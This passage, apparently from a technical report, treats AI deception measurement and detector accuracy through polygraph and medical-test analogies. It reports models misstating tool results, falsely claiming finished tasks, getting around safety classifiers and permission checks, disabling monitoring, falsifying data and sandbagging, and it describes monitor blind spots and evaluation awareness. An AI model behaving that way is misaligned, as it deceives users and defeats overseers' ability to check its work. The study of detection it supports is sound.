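| Presents information as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it has not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
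| Uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 2 | 35 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The measured rates for GPT-5.4 add up to 1.1% of responses if no response falls into two categories. If the categories overlap as much as possible, the total is 0.32%. Neither figure shows that GPT-5.4 is more honest than GPT-5-thinking, because the graders and categories differed. Only the first row requires evidence that the model knew better, and none requires a strategy. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so an operator of a coding agent could not assume these rates apply.

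For coding agents, OpenAI (2026) reports a simulation of its model GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 tasks taken from its employees' use. A monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged another 13.6% for milder problems, including overstating confidence or success. None reached the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan and is the closest of the levels to strategic deception.

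In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.01% for the same serious behaviour in two earlier models. OpenAI has since increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, so some of the difference may come from the added categories.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that in under 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs), the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic gives the same upper figure for similar behaviour by another model, Claude Opus 5.

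The 2.1% figure for 2025 includes minor misstatements to users, while the 2026 figure of under 0.01% covers attempts to get around safeguards, most of which may have involved no lie. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that deception fell.

### Forecasting a new model's rate

A developer may need a base rate before anyone has used the new model. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. They then count how many of these responses are deceptive. The forecasts in the table come from this method.

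The forecast for invented or misstated tool results was nearly exact, even though the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. The forecast for using the browser as a calculator was too low by a factor of 21. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. But it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, which are the ones developers most need to know about. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

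Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The coding simulation for GPT-6 Astra was less convincing. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

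### Correcting for the detector's errors

OpenAI's 2.1% for GPT-5-thinking is a flag rate, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision, another name for PPV, at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%. Multiplying the flag rate by precision gives the share of all responses that are correctly flagged. Dividing by recall then adds the deceptive responses that the monitor missed:

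true rate = flag rate × precision / recall = 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

The correction is small because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. For o3 it gives 4.6%.

This calculation assumes that the monitor is as precise on real traffic as on the internal dataset, but precision depends on the base rate. If half the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, a precision of 81% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. In real use it flagged only 2.1% of all responses, so its false positive rate there must have been far lower. Either deceptive conversations made up much less than half of the dataset, or its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary ones. If precision on real traffic were 40%, the true rate of deception would be 1.0%. OpenAI could measure that precision directly by having people review a random sample of the production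 flags.

A developer who knows the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate can use a more general correction. The flag rate is the denominator of the formula for PPV:

flag rate = p·Se + (1−p)·FPR

Solving for the base rate p gives

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

The detector in the first example had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flagged 585 of 10,000 responses. The formula gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. But if the developer had measured the false positive rate as 4.5%, the estimate would be 1.6%. At 5.5% it would be 0.4%, and at 6% it would be negative.

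The correction becomes useless when deception is much rarer than false alarms. If 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, this detector would flag 5.0085% of responses instead of the 5% it would flag if none were. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.0085 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 25 million responses known to be honest. The rate would also have to stay the same in use. If the detector flags 90% of jokes and fiction, and their share of traffic grows by one percentage point, the flag rate rises by about 0.85 points, 100 times the increase caused by deceptive responses.

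Reviewing the flagged responses avoids the subtraction, but a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain only about two lies. To estimate such a low rate, a developer needs a detector with far fewer false alarms or a second, more accurate test for the flagged responses.

### When a sample contains no cases

Developers often look for serious deception and find none. If they checked n independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule holds because, if the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

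The monitor flagged none of the 54,218 simulated tasks at the highest severity, so the upper bound on the rate of such cases is 0.0055%, or about 1 in 18,000. This assumes that the monitor would have caught every case. If it caught only half, the bound would double to about 1 in 9,000. Even half may be too high for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI removed the descriptions of known categories from the monitor's instructions one at a time, the monitor gave fewer than half of the serious cases the right severity.

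Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version of this reasoning when they looked for new kinds of misalignment in about 700,000 samples. The rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 233,000, but they assumed that their audit would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. These assumptions raised the bound to about 1 in 35,000. Even a sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

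A developer can look for rarer events by sampling more heavily from risky situations and then adjusting for their share of traffic. Suppose 1% of traffic consists of tasks in which an agent could gain from lying. If a sample of 100,000 such tasks contains no lies, the upper bound on the rate of lying in these tasks is 3 in 100,000, and they contribute at most 3 in 10 million to the overall rate. This sample provides no information about lies in the other 99% of traffic.

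The bound applies only to the situations that were sampled. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and the model falsified nothing. The rule of three puts the rate with that prompt below 0.015%, but without the explanation it was 0.17%. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

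### Many conversations, one model

A developer who screens 10,000 conversations with one model tests the same subject 10,000 times, unlike an agency that screens 10,000 different employees, a few of whom may be spies. The prompts and the random choice of words differ between conversations, but the same weights produce every response. If those weights contain a hidden aim, every copy of the model has it, even though most copies may never encounter a situation in which they act on it.

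The share of deceptive responses is still a frequency, and an operator can use it to predict how many flags will be correct. Whether the model has a hidden aim is a separate question, with one yes-or-no answer for the whole model. Nobody has counted hidden aims in a large population of similar models, so there is no base rate like the 6.6 women in 1,000 who have breast cancer. Earlier models are a poor substitute. Even if a developer had released 20 and knew that none had a hidden aim, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 15%. That estimate would also treat the models as independent, although they are closely related.

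The developer therefore has to start with a judgement, which evidence can then change. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and expects that a model with such an aim would lie to further it in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If a perfect detector found no such lies in 54,218 tasks, Bayes' rule would reduce the 10% to about 0.05%. But if the model would lie in only 1 of every million tasks, the same result would reduce the 10% only to 9.5%. The developer can't get either the 10% or the expected frequency of lying from the sample.

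Anthropic states its conclusions on this question as judgements. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the main risks Anthropic was considering. In September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

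## Measuring accuracy under the conditions of use

To predict how often a flag will be right, an operator needs the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate as well as the base rate. Developers usually measure the first two while building the detector, using lies and honest responses they have collected. Polygraph researchers and doctors have long seen tests look better at this stage than later.

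### Mock crimes and confessions

Volunteers who fail a polygraph test about a mock crime lose little. Among the laboratory set-ups the National Research Council reviewed, only one had consequences that mattered to participants outside the polygraph room, and that study was too small to be useful.

Higher stakes could make the polygraph more or less accurate. Guilty people may react more strongly when they have more to lose, but so may innocent people who fear a false accusation. The National Research Council could not tell from theory or the available data whether laboratory studies, where less is at stake, understate or overstate the polygraph's accuracy.

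It said with more confidence that other differences make lies easier to detect in the laboratory than in the field. A participant in a mock crime has just committed one clearly defined act and knows it, whereas an employee in a screening test may be unsure what counts as a breach. Laboratory examiners also tend to be better trained and to have better-maintained equipment.

Studies of real suspects avoid the pretence, but researchers have trouble establishing who told the truth. They often rely on confessions, and the test itself affects who confesses. An examiner who sees a suspect fail may press for an admission, and if the suspect confesses, the case enters the study as a correct result. A guilty suspect who passes is less likely to face such questioning, and if nobody solves the case, the error never enters the study.

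Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph that catches 70 of them, and half of those 70 confess. Other evidence later exposes 3 of the 30 who passed. The researchers now have 38 confirmed culprits, of whom 35 failed the test, so they report a sensitivity of 92% for a test that really has a sensitivity of 70%. In general,

reported sensitivity = Se·c₁ / (Se·c₁ + (1−Se)·c₂)

where c₁ is the share of guilty people whose guilt the researchers can confirm among those who failed, and c₂ is the same share among those who passed. The reported figure is right only if the two shares are equal.

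An examiner's prior knowledge of a case can also influence the result. In an experiment by Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar, examiners' expectations changed how they scored charts that earlier scoring had left inconclusive, but not charts with a clear result.

The validation study of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage reported a specificity of about 78%, which was probably too high because examiners could remove some false alarms from the results. Researchers had told the deceptive participants to confess when confronted, so anyone who failed the test but did not confess was probably innocent, and the examiner could look for another explanation for the strong reactions. Nobody looked for similar reasons to drop correct verdicts.

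### Clear cases and borderline ones

Medical tests also seldom perform as well in general use as in their first evaluations, according to the National Research Council, which cites work from Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 to Lijmer and colleagues in 1999. Those evaluations typically compare people who definitely have a disease with people who definitely don't, and neither group has other conditions that might affect the result. In everyday practice, many patients have an earlier or milder form of the disease, and many of those without it have another illness or take drugs that interfere with the test. Epidemiologists call the resulting error spectrum bias.

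Sensitivity and the false positive rate are averages over a particular mix of cases, although the formula for PPV treats them as fixed properties of a test. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. If every cancer patient in a trial has an advanced tumour, the measured sensitivity will be 95%. In a clinic where 80% of the tumours are early, it will be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%, or 59%. Suppose the test also flags 2% of healthy people and 20% of people with a benign disease of the same organ. A trial that recruits only healthy volunteers as controls will then give a false positive rate much too low for a clinic where many patients have the benign disease.

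Medicine has a version of the confession problem, called verification bias. Doctors often use a test's result to decide who gets the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, so they confirm many of the cases the test found and few of those it missed. An AI developer who reviewed only flagged responses would make the same mistake.

### Early results and a harder benchmark

Deception probes looked very accurate in early tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or the model's responses to simple role-play scenarios. They tested the probes in settings meant to be more realistic, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With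 the threshold set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the probe and could reproduce its performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the chat responses, instead of the 99th percentile of the responses' average scores. When they set the threshold so that 1% of the chat responses exceeded it, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The discrepancy could not have shown up in the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

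Researchers who reuse these test sets can also introduce spectrum bias. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses four of them, in which a language model has labelled each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and removes the ambiguous ones. That is reasonable for comparing probes with each other, but it is like leaving borderline patients out of a trial, because a detector in use would have to score the ambiguous responses too.

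Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released later in 2025, gave much worse results. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote in seven settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs had near-chance balanced accuracy in most of these settings, again with a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 0.5.

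The activations contained information about deception, but a probe trained on other data transferred poorly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained an ordinary linear probe on other data and tested it in four of the settings, where its AUROC averaged 0.47. Probes trained on half of a setting's responses and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, although they had the advantage of reading activations from a follow-up question about deception. In one setting, where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the transferred probe's AUROC was about 0.14, so it usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

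### Instructed liars and trained liars

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared models instructed to lie with models that had learned to lie in training. For the instructed lies, they tested 31 models on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked the questions again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying.

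The trained lies came from 13 model organisms built from two Qwen models. Some learned that the user was a woman and used this when translating into French, where the grammar can depend on gender, but denied knowing the user's gender if asked. Others deliberately got maths questions wrong, but only in English, and denied doing so.

A model organism is a useful test only if it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found limited evidence that most of them did. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives before being trained to have any. Cooney and colleagues therefore checked their own organisms' written reasoning for the belief and gave them new tasks that called for the belief without mentioning it. The better of the two base models acted on the belief about gender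 in 78% of such tasks, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

The table gives median results for three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its response and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
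|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers three times out of four, but at the threshold its developers had set using ordinary instructions, it did hardly better than guessing.

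A fourth detector, a language model that read the organisms' written reasoning, did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads it. A polygraph study that included only suspects who confessed would have a similar bias.

Training was not the only cause of the losses. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, the instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance. Those two detectors apparently could not detect this kind of lie, whether it came from training or from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training does seem to have caused that probe's drop.

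Models can also lie without being instructed or specially trained to do so. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split one test set by whether someone had added an instruction to deceive. The detector's AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. Spontaneous deception matters most to an operator, but an average over both kinds would depend mostly on how many instructed lies the test set contained.

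### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie would recognise others. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In one, a model agreed with a user's mistake; in another, it played chess badly because a high rating would get it shut down. The researchers trained Gemma 3 language models to say whether the models themselves had lied. They used half of the kinds of lie for training and the rest for testing. Unlike probes, these detectors read the conversation.

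Training raised the AUROC on familiar kinds of lie from 0.60 to 0.95, but on unfamiliar kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. Detectors transferred between lies that resembled each other on the surface. For example, one trained to recognise false denials of one ability also recognised deliberately bad chess, while detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. Combining more datasets did not help, but problems with Hopkins and colleagues' labels may explain some of the failure.

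Hollinsworth and colleagues got a more hopeful result two months later with far more data. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds, and performance on a separate test of sabotage by agents was still improving at the full size of the training set. They also tested the probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

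So the losses Cooney and colleagues found are not a fixed limit on what probes can do. But the organisms may have been fairly easy to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each one whether it had answered truthfully and compared its probabilities of answering yes and no. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A model that tried harder to conceal its goal might not show this tendency to confess.

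In the sabotage tests, the agents were told to carry out a hidden task, much as participants in a polygraph study are told to steal. The researchers got good results on one set of tasks by asking, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" On a set of longer tasks, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false positives. A polygraph examiner can be similarly specific when asking about a particular robbery, but not when screening.

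### What AUROC leaves out

*AgentDecept* tested a probe on agents that sometimes misreported what they had done in everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The transcripts came from Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. For outright false claims, the probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught far fewer deceptive cases when fewer false positives were allowed. It caught all 37 at a 5% false positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and only 7 (18.9%) at 1%.

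These figures are compatible because the AUROC is an average of sensitivity over every possible false positive rate, from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. If a detector catches a share s of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, its AUROC can be as high as

0.01·s + 0.99

A detector that caught no lies at that false positive rate could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99. Most of the AUROC reflects thresholds that would flag far too many honest responses for screening.

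With only 37 deceptive cases, the sensitivities are also imprecise. At the 1% setting, the data are consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The false positive rate is the share of honest turns that the probe flags, while the sensitivity is the share of deceptive tasks that it flags. Tasks in the benchmark average about 16 turns, so a 1% false positive rate per turn could mean false alarms on anywhere from 1% to 16% of honest tasks.

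AUROC can rank detectors in the wrong order for screening. Al Zami and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3.3 70B in five Liars' Bench settings. They built one from the difference between the model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. Another used the difference between its activations on questions it could answer and on questions nobody could. The last column of the table shows the share of lies caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of the honest answers in the same setting.

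| Detector | Mean AUROC | Lies caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both differences combined | 0.91 | 38% |
| Deceptive against honest characters | 0.90 | 47% |
| Answerable against unanswerable questions | 0.83 | 21% |
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.78 | 32% |

The probe in the last row had the lowest AUROC, but it caught 50% more lies than the detector above it. At the 1% setting, every detector in this comparison missed more than half of the lies on each of the four models.

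### Ordinary chat as the comparison group

Many of these studies set their thresholds on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca serves the same purpose as the healthy volunteers in a medical trial. Its examples give a model little reason to lie, and few of the answers resemble lies.

One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 even though it responded mainly to the words "I do not know". The models in the test either admitted or denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. At a threshold that flagged 1% of Alpaca responses, the detector flagged 88% of the lies, nearly all of which were denials, but also 95% of the honest denials. These false alarms had little effect on its balanced accuracy because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

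The false positive rate in real use is an average over all the honest text the model writes. If 95% of that text resembled Alpaca and 5% consisted of denials like these, the detector would flag 5.7% of it (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 95%), almost six times the rate its developer measured.

A threshold set on ordinary chat can also be too high. In the same setting, a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies. It scored most of them above the honest answers to the same kind of question, but all of them fell below the threshold. The test therefore needs to include honest responses from the situations in which the operator expects lies. If the operator's traffic is mostly chat, the test also needs to include chat, because even a low error rate there will produce many false alarms.

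### Model organisms and mock crimes

AI researchers have a great advantage over polygraph researchers because they can train a model to have a hidden goal. They then know which of its denials are false and can count the lies a detector missed without waiting for a confession.

However, Cooney and colleagues made their organisms by a method close to instruction. They described the hidden behaviour in a prompt, collected a model's responses, edited them slightly, and trained the model to give the same kind of response without the prompt. They warn that the trained behaviour probably still resembles prompted behaviour, and that real deception could emerge at any stage of training and look different inside the model. They also did not train any organism to evade the detectors.

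Verifying what such an organism believes is also itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can already detect. Polygraph researchers disagreed about whether real stakes would make their test more or less accurate, and there is similar uncertainty about detectors for AI models. All four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were instructed, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the same is true of lies a model has its own reasons to tell.

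Model organisms are still better evidence than instructed lies, and there is little reason to trust a detector that fails on them in harder cases. Results on model organisms suggest how far accuracy can fall when the setting changes, as do tests on data collected by other people. The combined detector in the table above had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues then froze their method and ran versions of it on eight test sets from Aletheia's Quest, a public lie-detection competition that used mostly different models. The average fell to 0.66, which would have placed 16th among 30 entries. The instruction-pair probe, the worst of the four on Liars' Bench, averaged 0.78 and would have placed 5th.

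### What a validation report should contain

Someone deciding whether to use a deception detector should be able to find the following in its validation report:

- The source of the lies in the test, with separate results for instructed, trained and spontaneous ones. At least some should be of kinds that the detector's training data did not include.
- How the developers established which responses were lies, and whether the detector, or anything similar to it, played a part. If they used real traffic, they should have reviewed a random sample of unflagged responses as carefully as the flagged ones.
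- How many ambiguous responses they left out, and how the results change if they count them all as lies or all as honest.
- The false positive rate on a random sample of the intended traffic, and separately on honest responses that look like lies, such as truthful denials and reports of failed tasks. The sample has to be large. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 honest responses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.
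- The threshold, the data they used to set it, and the sensitivity at that threshold, with the number of lies it is based on. They should set the threshold on different data from the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs for the sabotage tests on the test data itself, which tends to make the results look slightly better than they would on new data. An AUROC is a useful addition but can't replace these figures.
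- The unit for both rates, whether responses, turns or whole tasks. It should be the same for both.
- Results for one fixed version of the detector in every setting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting these beside the results of probes refitted to each setting, so that readers can see how much of the performance depends on refitting.
- A test by outsiders, on data the developers had not seen, using the model that the operator intends to screen.

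## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Suppose an operator screens a million conversations with a detector that flags 95% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the honest ones. These rates are optimistic, since Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of false denials of a hidden goal with a false positive rate of 3%. The table shows the results at three base rates. Its last row lowers the sensitivity to 18.9%, which is what the *AgentDecept* probe achieved when it flagged 1% of honest turns.

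| Base rate | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Lies missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 1,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0 or 1 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.9% | 189 | 9,990 | 811 | 1.9% |

A base rate of 1 in 50 is close to OpenAI's figure for GPT-5-thinking, but that figure included minor deception. Nobody knows the rate of strategic deception, which could be 1 in 100,000 or lower.

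The number of false alarms hardly changes with the base rate, because nearly all conversations are honest in every case. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and to about 0.001% at 1 in 100,000.

A published PPV is therefore useful only alongside its base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, reports that about 60% of its best monitor's alerts are correct "at realistic base rates". The base rate in its test set was 8.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same monitor's alerts would be correct 1.7% of the time.

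A detector that catches fewer cases can still produce more reliable flags. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares AI systems that check the citations in academic papers. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini detects fewer bad citations but raises far fewer false alarms. But an operator who looked only at PPV, the share of flags that are correct, would keep raising the threshold and miss more lies, so the choice of threshold also has to account for the harm a missed lie does.

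### Weighing false alarms against missed lies

The National Research Council describes a standard statistical rule for minimising the total expected cost of errors. Applied to a deception detector, it is to flag a conversation when

likelihood ratio > (1−p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the conversation's score is among deceptive conversations than among honest ones, and p is the base rate. The evidence has to be stronger when lies are rarer, but it can be weaker when a miss does more harm relative to a false alarm.

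If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a missed lie does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag any conversation with a likelihood ratio above 999/100, or about 10. A conversation with a ratio of 20 has only a 2% chance of being deceptive, but the operator should still flag it because the expected harm of ignoring it is about twice that of flagging it. With the same relative harms, the threshold would be about 0.5 at a base rate of 1 in 50 and about 1,000 at 1 in 100,000.

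The rule applies to each conversation's own score, so the PPV of all flags can be misleading. The National Research Council's polygraph calculations assume that honest and deceptive scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if the sensitivity is 95% and the false positive rate is 1%, a score exactly at the threshold is only about four times as common among deceptive conversations as among honest ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 8.7% of all flags are correct, but a conversation with that score has only a 0.4% chance of being deceptive.

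That threshold is too low if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising it until the likelihood ratio at the threshold is 10 would cut the false positive rate to about 0.5% and the sensitivity to 92%. The operator would miss 30 more lies, which is as bad as 3,000 false alarms, but would avoid about 4,800 false alarms. The original threshold would be right only if a miss were about 260 times as bad as a false alarm.

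For Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests, for example, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, they reflect both how bad each error is and how rare attacks are, so they don't imply that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. In the cost rule, they correspond to a likelihood ratio of 10. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

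The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The probe design they selected with that weight flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. They found the miss rates too high and raised the weight to 5, which increased the false positive rate to 0.7% and cut the misses to 8.6%.

The National Research Council warned that the harm from errors, the base rate and the spread of scores are "rarely known". It considered the harm from an undetected spy the hardest to estimate. Of 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, many were low-level staff who naively tried to sell some secrets, but a successful spy can do enormous damage. A model's lies also vary in severity, from falsely claiming to have read a file to concealing sabotage. An operator can at least try a range of plausible estimates of harm and see how far the threshold moves.

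The operator can also use different thresholds for different tasks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of calling someone back before a high-value transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. It adds that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate, and therefore the PPV. For a coding agent, the operator could set a lower threshold for reports on security fixes than for reports on formatting. If the operator left some tasks unscreened, it would miss any lies in them.

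### Fixing the number of flags

An operator who can't estimate the harm from misses and false alarms can start with the number of conversations reviewers have time to read. If they can read 1,000 out of each million, the operator flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. This method requires no estimate of the base rate and keeps the workload predictable.

However, the workload then stays the same even when the amount of deception changes. If a new model lies in 1 conversation in 100, a million conversations contain 10,000 deceptive ones, and reviewers who read the top 1,000 see at most a tenth of them. If it lies in 1 in 100,000, only 10 are deceptive, so at least 990 of the 1,000 flags are false, however good the detector is. An increase in high-scoring honest conversations, such as fiction, can also push deceptive ones out of the top 1,000.

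When a flag triggers an automatic response, users' tolerance for interruptions limits how many flags a system can raise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million, and its developers considered that rate a barrier to using it. The new one flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. A system can raise far more flags when they only send exchanges to another model. In one version, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

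Developers can instead fix the sensitivity and accept the resulting number of false alarms. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did this when using a detector to choose which responses in a training set should go to an expensive, more reliable labeller. At 90% sensitivity, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses from models with more than a billion parameters when it had been trained on the same kind of data. When the researchers trained it on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful responses from Qwen models. An operator who planned for the first rate could therefore get more than ten times as many false alarms as expected.

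### Turning a score into a probability

The rule for weighing misses against false alarms is easier to apply if the detector's score is a probability. The operator then flags a conversation when the probability of deception exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If the loss from a miss is 100 times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

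A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, but it is not necessarily a reliable probability. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. *WOLF* (2025), which tests language models in the party game Werewolf, explains that a suspicion of 0.6 should correspond to deception about 60% of the time. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions if it gives every case the same average probability.

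A detector calibrated at one base rate gives the wrong probabilities at another. Flores and colleagues note that developers deliberately build many medical tools on data in which the condition is more common than in practice. Deception researchers do the same; exactly half of the transcripts in Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set contain falsehoods.

Suppose a detector calibrated on such data gives a conversation a score of 0.9, which means that nine deceptive conversations have this score for every honest one. In use, honest conversations might outnumber deceptive ones by 999 to 1. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

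corrected odds = original odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

A 90% probability of deception corresponds to odds of 9. That figure assumes a base rate of 1 in 2, or odds of 1. If the base rate is instead 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1/999, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/999) / 1, or about 0.009, and the probability of deception is 0.9%. At a base rate of 1 in 50, it would be 16%.

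This correction assumes that the proportions of deceptive and honest conversations have changed, but not what each kind looks like. If users start asking for more fiction, the honest conversations will look different, and the developer has to recalibrate on newly labelled traffic. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) suggests checking the assumption by comparing the AUROC on real traffic with the AUROC in development. A change in the base rate alone leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a clear difference means something else has changed too.

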